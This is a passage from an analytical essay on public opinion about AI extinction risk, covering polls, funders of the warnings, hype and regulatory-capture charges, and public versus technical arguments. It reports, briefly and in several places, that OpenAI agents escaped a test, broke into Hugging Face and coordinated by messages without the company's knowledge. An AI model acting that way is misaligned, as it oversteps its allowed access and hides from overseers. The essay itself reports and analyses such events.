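People who are "somewhat concerned" about extinction may be much more concerned about other effects of AI. In April 2026, 18 per cent of YouGov's respondents were very concerned about AI ending the human race. The survey also covered 15 other possible effects, showing each person a random ten, and a larger share of respondents was very concerned about each of these. The shares ranged from 37 per cent for the reinforcement of social biases to 63 per cent for deepfakes, with job losses at 45 per cent.

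One of the 15 was a decline of human oversight in decision-making. 57 per cent were very concerned about this and another 23 per cent were somewhat concerned, which made it far more widespread than the fear of extinction. It is a fear about control, but it is closer to the gradual dependence that Butler and Kaczynski described than to a machine that resists being switched off.

AI also ranks below several other possible causes of extinction. In April 2023, 46 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI causing extinction, but YouGov found later that month that at least four other causes concerned more people. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three likely causes, and the most common answers were nuclear war (55 per cent), climate change (34 per cent) and a pandemic (26 per cent). Britons had ranked the same three causes in the same order in 2023, with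 similar figures.

Britons are far more likely to express concern about AI when asked about it directly than to rank it among the leading threats to humanity. In December 2025, 75 per cent told YouGov they were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity, while in 2023 only 17 per cent chose AI as one of the three most likely causes of human extinction. Opinion may have shifted in the two and a half years between the polls, but it is unlikely to have moved by 58 points. The 2025 question also covered threats well short of extinction. When YouGov asked Britons in 2023 what first came to mind about AI, 17 per cent thought of its apocalyptic potential and 52 per cent thought of everyday matters such as jobs.

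People also tend to raise other subjects when they can answer in their own words. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021), by Kelley, Yang and colleagues, reported on a July 2019 survey of 10,005 people in eight countries. Coders sorted respondents' feelings about AI under 92 labels, including "AI takes over", but a takeover was not among the four broad themes that the researchers found and used as their title. The survey predated ChatGPT, but the mixture of fears persisted in 2026. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a Minnesota truck driver interviewed about the AP-NORC poll named the loss of jobs, including his own, as his main concern and then brought up *The Terminator*.

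### Who is most worried

For several years, Americans' concern that AI would end humanity differed little by political leaning. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned. As late as April 2026, YouGov found 52 per cent of Democrats and 48 per cent of Republicans concerned, a gap that could be due to chance. By September, the figures were 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

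Liberals and Democrats are not quite the same group, so these figures do not date the split exactly, but other polls from that autumn show a similar divide. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks very serious. President Trump had dismissed the warnings by then, and voters often follow their party's leaders, but none of these polls tested whether that explains the split. The division was far from complete, since 60 per cent of Trump's voters in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70 per cent of those who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024.

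Age differences have shifted too. In Monmouth's 2023 poll, people aged 55 and over were the most worried about the threat to human existence, at 61 per cent, according to NJB Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence*. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, the share was between 43 and 48 per cent in every age group. By October, people under 30 expressed more concern to AP-NORC than people over 60 did. Worry about jobs may explain much of this shift. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on employment, and Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had cooled most among young adults.

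People who use AI regularly are more optimistic about it than the general public. In June 2025, 51 per cent of those who used it at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, about twice the share among Americans as a whole. They may use AI because they already liked it, so this doesn't show that using it reassures people. Familiarity also doesn't seem to remove the fear of extinction. In late 2024, 49 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36 per cent of all adults. However, these people were judging their own knowledge, and some may have just read more alarming articles.

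Evidence from other countries mostly concerns AI in general. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2019 world poll in which 41 per cent of people expected AI mostly to help their country over the next 20 years and 30 per cent expected it mostly to harm it. People in Asian countries were more hopeful than people in Western ones. The researchers warn that online panels in Brazil, India and Nigeria over-represent city dwellers, and that Indian respondents are especially likely to give the answers they think are expected, so comparisons between countries need care. The three repeated questions about extinction were all asked in the United States or Britain, so they can't show whether the fear spread in the same way elsewhere.

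### Whether the warnings moved opinion

If warnings from famous people were the main cause of public concern, concern should rise after each wave of warnings. This can't be tested for 2014 and 2015, because Monmouth's first poll came after Hawking and Musk had spoken. In 2023 the share of Britons choosing AI as a likely cause of extinction more than doubled, but the release of ChatGPT, the pause letter and the statement on extinction all came between the two polls, so their effects can't be separated. In the United States, concern was no higher in November 2023, after the statement and the Bletchley summit, than in April, and then it fell.

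The fear of extinction rose 6 percentage points between March and June 2025, more likely because Americans were turning against AI in general than because of *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025. A 6-point rise represents about 16 million American adults, whereas the scenario's website had almost a million visitors in its first weeks. Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the call for a ban both came after the rise.

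General opinion of AI continued to worsen for a while. In April 2025, 44 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. By March 2026 the figure was 55 per cent (Bloomberg, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54 to 64 per cent (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Both increases came before the attack on Hugging Face. In September, after the attack and the warnings from company heads, the figure for daily life was 53 per cent, practically unchanged from March.

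Concern about extinction, by contrast, rose among liberals in 2026, by much more than chance would explain. The summer's events may therefore have made part of the public more afraid of AI's long-term dangers without changing what most people expected from it in their own lives. That fear may not last. The concern that YouGov measured just after the pause letter had fallen 10 points by the end of 2024.

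## Who promoted the worry, and the charges of hype and distraction

Five small organisations produced most of the books and letters that brought the fear of superintelligence to the public. Critics have accused these organisations, and the AI companies that later joined in, of advertising the technology, helping large firms shut out rivals, and drawing attention away from harm AI already does.

### Five organisations and their donors

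Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, to speed up the development of AI. He then came to fear what a superintelligent system might do, and by 2005, when the institute moved to Silicon Valley, it was studying how to manage the danger. The investor Peter Thiel helped pay for its Singularity Summits. In 2011 its offices were still four apartments in Berkeley. It sold its name and the summits in December 2012 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) a month later.

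Donations grew after the celebrity warnings of 2014. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith wrote his report, recommended about $2.1 million for MIRI in 2019 and another $7.7 million in 2020, each over two years. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave MIRI several million dollars' worth of it in 2021. For most of this time MIRI did mathematical research on how to control advanced AI. By 2023 it no longer expected such research to succeed in time, so it turned to policy and public campaigning and called for an international agreement to halt progress towards machines smarter than people. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book resulted from that change.

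Two of the other organisations were university institutes. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and wrote *Superintelligence* there. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended granting it up to about £13.4 million. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped to build Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012.

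Tallinn also helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014, with Tegmark, Krakovna and others. Journalists often described its pause letter as Musk's. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the Musk Foundation gave the institute about $4.2 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. But Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper that year. Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, the youngest of the five, in 2022, and Open Philanthropy gave it about $5 million that year.

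Much of this money came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find where their money or careers will do the most good. Some conclude that preventing extinction should come first, because it would also protect everyone who might live in the future. This emphasis on the far future is called longtermism. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange turned out to be a front for fraud, was another major backer of the movement before his arrest, according to New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*.

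A handful of donors with similar beliefs therefore paid for a large part of the campaign. That doesn't make the beliefs wrong, but agreement among five organisations that share donors and founders is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent ones. Some of the donors also had ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

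### Whether fear sells

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour made one of the strongest charges of hype. He read insiders' warnings of extinction as a boast that nothing matters more than what they are building, and as a claim that it deserves unprecedented investment. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* compared such warnings to the alarm over Facebook's influence on elections, which helped Facebook because nothing appeals to advertisers more than a machine that can persuade anyone of anything.

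Warnings of extinction have not deterred investors. In September 2026, Peck described the prospect of an apocalypse as "surprisingly bullish" in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*. But investors might have invested as much without the warnings. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, and find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the growth. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry.

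A few days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the editors of the technology site TechCrunch debated whether AI companies' warnings were sincere or a way of showing off. According to a Chinese account of their discussion, 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), Kirsten Korosec thought that stories of models breaking through their limits work as a boast even if nobody plans them that way, since nobody worries about losing control of a weak machine. Sean O'Kane answered that the recent incidents did not look like packaged publicity and gave the impression that some companies had not mastered their own models. Anthony Ha distinguished Coxon, who gave up a job to issue the warning, from executives who issue warnings but stay in their jobs.

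Ha's distinction is useful. The warnings did not begin mainly with people who had something to advertise, as they should have if they were only advertising. Good, Vinge and Bostrom wrote before there was any product. Russell and Bengio are university scientists. Hinton left Google before he spoke. Kokotajlo refused to promise OpenAI that he would not criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. A company that profited from frightening people would also have little reason to keep its staff quiet, yet Swoboda and colleagues report that some OpenAI employees complained to the American financial regulator in 2024 that the company's agreements stopped staff from reporting safety risks.

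Most of these people have something to gain, though. Techdirt is harshest on campaigners such as Yudkowsky, arguing that the panic itself is their product, whereas Altman at least has something else to sell. The objection applies to anyone who makes a living from studying a danger. It also applies to some of the sceptics, such as the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who have a book to sell too, *The AI Con*. The publisher's description of the book presents fears of an AI takeover as symptoms of corporate hype.

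The charge is harder to answer when it concerns company heads, who warn that AI could cause extinction but keep building it. They usually explain that someone less careful would otherwise build it first. This may be sincere, but their shareholders would also like them to believe it. After Coxon resigned, the head of an alignment team at Anthropic put the risk that AI would kill everyone in the next ten years at more than 10 per cent. Ha pointed out that nobody could check how he had reached the figure.

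Many critics also claim that the companies don't have the power they boast of. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Bender telling the BBC in May 2026 that the warnings belonged to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Two months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Epoch AI, which sells no models, had already found a real jump in what Anthropic's Mythos could do with software flaws. So the companies' warnings about hacking had substance, whatever other purposes they served. Their warnings about extinction have no comparable outside check, and it is reasonable to discount those more heavily when they come from someone who owns shares in an AI company.

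### Rules that would shut out rivals

Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Applied to AI, the charge is that the largest companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that only they can afford to follow. This charge is hard to reconcile with some versions of the hype charge. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that the image of an all-powerful AI "weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (quoted in Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). If so, promoting that image would work against companies that want strict rules.

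Their lobbying is a better guide to what they wanted than their speeches are. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. The Center for AI Safety helped draft it, according to Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026). OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although Altman and Hassabis had signed the centre's statement on extinction a year earlier. Anthropic asked for changes that softened it, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

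SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened the biggest companies and spared almost every start-up, the opposite of what we would expect if the capture charge were right. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Swoboda and colleagues report that he objected, among other things, that it overlooked smaller models that could be just as disruptive. In Europe, OpenAI had lobbied to soften the planned AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation.

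The industry backed its policy preferences with money in the American elections of 2026. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a network of super PACs, which are campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override stricter state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* counts $80.8 million raised and $37.6 million spent across 50 races. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. The network's own figure was higher, at $125 million for the second half of 2025 alone, but NOTUS explains that this included affiliated advocacy groups.

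Public First, on the other side, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to its non-profit arm in February 2026, according to WYSU (2026). Amodei gave $1 million of his own, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the company's money on elections. By the end of June the non-profit had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). At that point, groups that wanted more regulation had spent nearly $28 million on elections and groups that wanted less had spent $22 million, according to Fortune (2026).

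The two networks fought hardest over one congressional seat in New York, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, was running in the Democratic primary. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to an opponent who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a victory for light regulation.

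After that the industry became more cautious with its political money. Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, and the people he interviewed thought the groups had noticed how much voters disliked AI. The most that Leading the Future spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

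On this evidence, the industry does not look united in asking for strict rules. Companies that hoped regulation would burden their rivals would not spend tens of millions of dollars opposing it. Bareis and colleagues name Andreessen among the people who helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy, which is hard to reconcile with how he spent his $25 million.

Anthropic fits the charge better, because it funds a campaign for tougher rules. But it would presumably do the same if it believed its own warnings, so its spending is not evidence of which motive is stronger. The details of the rules would be better evidence. A high threshold like the one in SB 1047 protects small firms but could still slow a challenger about to catch up with the leaders, or a company that gives its models away and cannot control what users do with them.

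### Future danger and present harm

The pause letter of 2023 cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), which had argued that language models string together likely words without understanding what they mean. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) criticised the letter within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with a few of its proposals, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals.

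They listed three harms that were already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media was spreading, and power was collecting in a few hands. They wanted the law to make companies disclose how they had built and trained their systems, and to hold companies responsible for the results. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, including artists whose work companies had used and workers traumatised by filtering chatbot output. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

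Gebru and colleagues accused the letter of addressing none of the ongoing harms, which was not quite fair, since it did ask about propaganda and lost jobs. Their stronger point was that people who picture "powerful digital minds" may blame a machine for something a company chose to do. An opinion article in Undark suggested that companies might like the subject of extinction because working on it would mean white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories, which cost very little compared with repairing the harm AI does to workers and the environment.

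Price, a founder of the Cambridge centre, replied to the Nature editorial against talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argued from a rule of safety engineering that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. He suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 per cent is 500,000 times that. Somebody could use the rule to demand attention for any imaginary catastrophe by making it big enough. Price replied to this objection that the probabilities experts gave for AI were far from tiny. His rule is a good reason not to dismiss the danger, but it doesn't help an official divide a budget between that danger and biased software.

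Swoboda and colleagues analysed the distraction argument more systematically. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral. As they reconstruct the argument, talk of existential risk distracts from present harm because it raises hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy while arguing for self-regulation, leads companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future.

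Swoboda and colleagues found little support for any of the four. They observed that executives have long dominated policy in other industries, and that tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down risks. Google took an image generator offline in 2024 because it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, so present failures still embarrassed companies. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues conceded that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data might do a lot to reduce discrimination but nothing to prevent loss of control.

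These examples show that present harms still got attention, but not how much more they would have got if nobody had mentioned extinction. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many of the claims bold and poorly supported. They interpret the same history differently, citing critics who think bills like SB 1047 pulled the American debate towards speculative threats, even though SB 1047 never became law.

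An experiment can supply the missing comparison, at least for public opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in all. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. They assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not tone.

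Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those were within ten years and how much they would matter. The table shows how the ratings changed among people who had read about existential risk. The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests because a few would seem meaningful by chance. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

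| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
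| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

If reading about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, the figures for those harms should be negative, but only one is. It narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance, and the effect disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with a larger American sample. The headlines did make people see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But people in the third experiment still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

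This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people forget about bias or lost jobs, but much weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, because participants read for a few minutes and answered straight away. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

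The critics were also complaining about how institutions use their resources. A person can raise one rating without lowering another, but a research council can't spend the same million pounds twice, and a regulator with six specialists has to decide what they will work on. To test whether concern about extinction takes resources away from work on discrimination, researchers would have to follow grants, staff and committee time over several years and estimate what would have happened without that concern. Neither the experiments nor Swoboda and colleagues' examples do this.

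Among the public, warnings of extinction may even lose out to talk of more immediate harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that warnings of extinction had failed to produce lasting mobilisation. They suggested that people avoid thinking about death and don't see their own lives reflected in such warnings. Concern rose more when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners who fear superintelligence therefore have a practical reason to talk about the harms that Gebru and her colleagues accused them of ignoring.

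## What the cases share, and how the public version differs from the technical argument

Between 2000 and 2026 the public heard about dangerous machines from very different people, who wanted very different things done.

| Case | Trigger | Speakers | Reasons given | Picture offered | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy's essay, 2000 | A talk with Kurzweil and his manuscript | A leading software engineer | Technologies that copy themselves put mass destruction within anyone's reach | Plague, grey goo, a robot species | Give up dangerous research | Much debate among technologists, no lasting campaign |
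| Celebrity warnings, 2014–15 | A Hollywood film and Bostrom's book | Hawking, Musk, Gates, Russell | Machines could redesign themselves faster than people evolve | A demon nobody can control | More safety research, perhaps regulation | Research grants, the founding of OpenAI |
| Three alarms, 2017–23 | Facebook's bots, LaMDA, the drone story | Journalists, a Google engineer, an Air Force colonel | Garbled dialogue, a chatbot's answers, a thought experiment | Machines that conspire, plead or kill | None in common | Corrections, which the stories outlived |
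| Letters of 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Hinton, Bengio, Musk, company heads | Laboratories were racing to build systems nobody understood | Minds that replace people, extinction | A six-month pause, then a "global priority" | No pause, the Bletchley summit |
| Campaign of 2025 | Companies' stated aim of building superintelligence | Yudkowsky, Soares, Kokotajlo, Tegmark and many public figures | Training produces goals nobody chose; also jobs and dignity | A helpful system that takes over | A ban | More than 50,000 signatures, no ban |
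| Attack and slowdown call, 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face and faster AI research | Coxon, Amodei, Altman, Musk | Agents had already broken out of a test | A swarm that takes over the internet | Slower development, outside evaluators | A voluntary accord, no measurable slowdown |

The demands varied, and later ones were not always stronger. Joy wanted scientists to abandon whole lines of research, the signatories of 2015 wanted more research, and the company heads of 2026 asked for less than the campaigners of 2025 had. The reasons behind the demands changed less. Most speakers explained why machines might become very capable but said little about why such machines would act against people. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control" it, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing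 down, but they did not mention what goals a machine might have. The main exceptions are the two long works of 2025 and Amodei's essay, which relied on the flawed goals of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### What went with wide attention

Famous speakers helped the warnings spread. Hawking, Musk and Gates made headlines with ideas that had reached few people when specialists published them. But a warning could also spread without a famous name. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the debate of September 2026, was a 27-year-old researcher. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces one of his posts, with 24.1 million views, and Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, credited him with drawing public attention to AI safety. Views are a crude measure, since one person can see a post several times and people also share things they find ridiculous.

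Lemoine and Hamilton were not celebrities either. Like Joy, Hinton and Coxon, they had jobs that suggested inside knowledge, and this may matter more than fame.

A product that people could try seems to have drawn attention to AI in 2023. The number of articles about AI on 18 large news sites rose about sixfold after ChatGPT came out. Many more people used chatbots in 2024, but that apparently didn't keep the public worried. By the end of that year, Americans were less concerned about extinction than they had been in April 2023.

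Only the 2026 case began with a well-documented escape from a test, and even then the debate peaked only when Coxon resigned, seven weeks after OpenAI's admission. The alarms of 2017 to 2023 had spread widely although none involved a real escape. The attack may have influenced the industry more than the public debate. Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for slowing down.

Six cases cannot establish what caused public concern. Choosing the best-known episodes selects warnings that attracted attention, and equally prominent people may have written others that went unnoticed. The features also overlap. In 2023, for example, a new product and warnings from famous scientists came close together. Three features that are each present or absent can combine in eight ways, so six cases cannot cover every combination.

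AI was also improving throughout, and press coverage was already growing before 2014, so whoever spoke that year might have found a larger audience than Joy did. A better test would be to show similar groups the same warning, attributed to different people, and measure what they thought afterwards, much as Hoes and Gilardi did with different headlines.

### Malice, minds and bodies

The public version is most clearly wrong about motive. Skynet and Musk's demon want to do harm, but in the technical argument a machine with a goal its makers did not intend can do harm without malice or feelings. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit the technical argument better than the film version, because they were trying to pass a test.

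The mistake is easy for sceptics to criticise. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One chose the idea that machines will become conscious and "try to eliminate humans like many movies". That is a fair criticism of the films, but it doesn't address the argument about goals.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, suggest why the mistake persists. They conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals, in 2021 and 2023, and used a computer to analyse about 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million Twitter posts. People tended to place AI on a single line from tool to humanlike coworker. Someone who thinks this way may decide that a machine without feelings must be a tool, and that a tool cannot resist its owner. The technical argument is about a machine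 that acts on its own without being like a person, and such a machine has no obvious place on the line.

The interviewees came from online networking events, so they do not represent the whole profession. One of them, a researcher at a leading AI laboratory, made a stronger objection than that machines lack malice. The researcher thought AI systems probably lacked "any overarching goal" and compared them to a cacophony of ten million personalities. If that is true, and remains true as systems improve, a machine would have no lasting goal to protect and much less reason to resist its makers.

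Both sides have also borrowed robot bodies from films. Musk told state governors about robots killing people in the street, and Ng made fun of people who worried about killer robots. A superintelligence would be software, and the agents of July 2026 did all their damage over computer networks, so the films are wrong about where the trouble would start. But a system that got rid of people would still need something, quite possibly robots, to run the power stations and make new chips. Carlsmith lists this need among the physical obstacles.

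### Awakenings and certainties

In films the danger often begins when a machine wakes up. The Washington Post's headline about LaMDA, the AI that had "come to life", followed the same plot. The technical argument does not depend on an awakening. A system's abilities can grow until it is hard to control, while people still think of it as a tool. Staff at OpenAI noticed an agent exchanging messages in late May 2026, about seven weeks before the company realised what its agents were doing. People who expect a machine to wake up may overlook signs like that.

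The public version is closer to the technical argument on speed. Good and Bostrom both took a very rapid rise seriously, and so do many researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They presented the argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this about an even chance of being broadly correct. They also asked how likely machines were to be vastly better than people at every profession two years and thirty years after they could do every task better and more cheaply. The median answers were 10 per cent and 60 per cent. Most respondents therefore found the mechanism plausible but did not expect it to produce a superintelligence within two years.

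Journalists are only partly to blame for the certainty of the public version. Some headlines turned guesses into flat statements, but the most confident warnings came from specialists such as Yudkowsky. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 per cent, with LeCun, who has put it below 1 per cent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reported that experts disagreed about how likely a loss of control was but broadly agreed that the AI of the time could not cause one. A newspaper that printed only one of these figures would badly misrepresent expert opinion.

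Shortening a warning can also reverse its effect. Anthis and his co-authors give the example of a campaigner who says that superintelligence is coming, so governments need strict rules. If people remember only the first half, it may excite investors and encourage them to move faster. They point out that Altman has called Yudkowsky critical to the decision to start OpenAI, but they did not measure how often warnings backfire this way.

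### One fear or several

The technical argument is about one danger, but the public version usually combines it with others. Joy wrote about germs and nanotechnology as well as robots, and the 2025 statement covered jobs, dignity and civil liberties. Journalists can also substitute one danger for another. In September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Chivers (2026) reported this under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, although a permanent loss of control could cause extinction but would not necessarily do so.

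Newspapers have mixed the dangers often enough for a computer to detect it. Anthis and colleagues used a program that places words close together if they appear in similar contexts, then looks for clusters. One cluster from the newspapers, which they labelled as campaigns about existential risk, had both "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons" among its five nearest terms. Autonomous weapons are a different danger from machines beyond human control, because an army that uses such a weapon normally intends to stay in control of it.

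Voters seem to connect the dangers too. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters to rate how likely 18 dangers were and how much harm each would do. Voters who thought AI was likely to cause a catastrophe, such as the collapse of civilisation, also tended to expect a financial meltdown. The experts' ratings of these dangers were less correlated.

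Voters who mix these dangers together are not necessarily confused. Someone who distrusts AI companies may reasonably expect them to cause several kinds of trouble, and one danger can lead to another. But the mixing makes it hard to tell which remedy people want. In autumn 2026, more Americans told Quinnipiac they were mainly concerned about people misusing AI than about agents acting on their own. Stricter customer checks might keep AI away from criminals, but they would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which escaped from the company's own test.

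### Where the public version holds up

Some popular stories summarise the technical argument quite well. HAL kills crew members because disconnecting it would endanger the mission, an example of instrumental convergence. Other stories came before the specialists' work. Jack Williamson's 1947 story, in which machines harm people by following a kindly order too thoroughly, appeared twelve years before Good wrote about giving machines the right aim. Butler had described people slowly becoming dependent on machines in 1863.

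Many ordinary people were also worried before most of the profession was. The Asilomar panel had hoped to reassure the public in 2009, but six years later 44 per cent of Americans said in a Monmouth poll that they were worried. Both of the panel's chairs later signed the statement on extinction. In October 2026 Ortutay and Sanders described AI that escapes human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern.

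Even the false alarms resemble later events. The 2017 alarm about Facebook's bots conspiring was false, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents did cooperate without the company's knowledge.

People can fear a technology early without being well informed about it. Someone who feared Skynet in 2009 knew nothing about how companies would train AI in 2026. Writers have imagined many machine revolts, and people remember the ones that proved most accurate. The Asilomar panel had better grounds for its view than most of the people it hoped to reassure, because the AI of 2009 could do so little.

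### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of experts go back well before ChatGPT. Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), asking when machines would reach a high, roughly human level of intelligence. The median answer was a 50% chance by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

AI Impacts has run larger surveys since 2016. In October 2023 it got answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, about 15 per cent of those it contacted. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. But when AI Impacts asked other respondents about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. An occupation is mostly a set of tasks, so the two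 dates should be close, and the gap of nearly 70 years suggests that the exact dates deserve little trust.

In the same survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. One version of the question was about the probability that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5 per cent and the mean as 16.2 per cent, from 1,321 replies. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very large figures. Sixty-eight per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad one.

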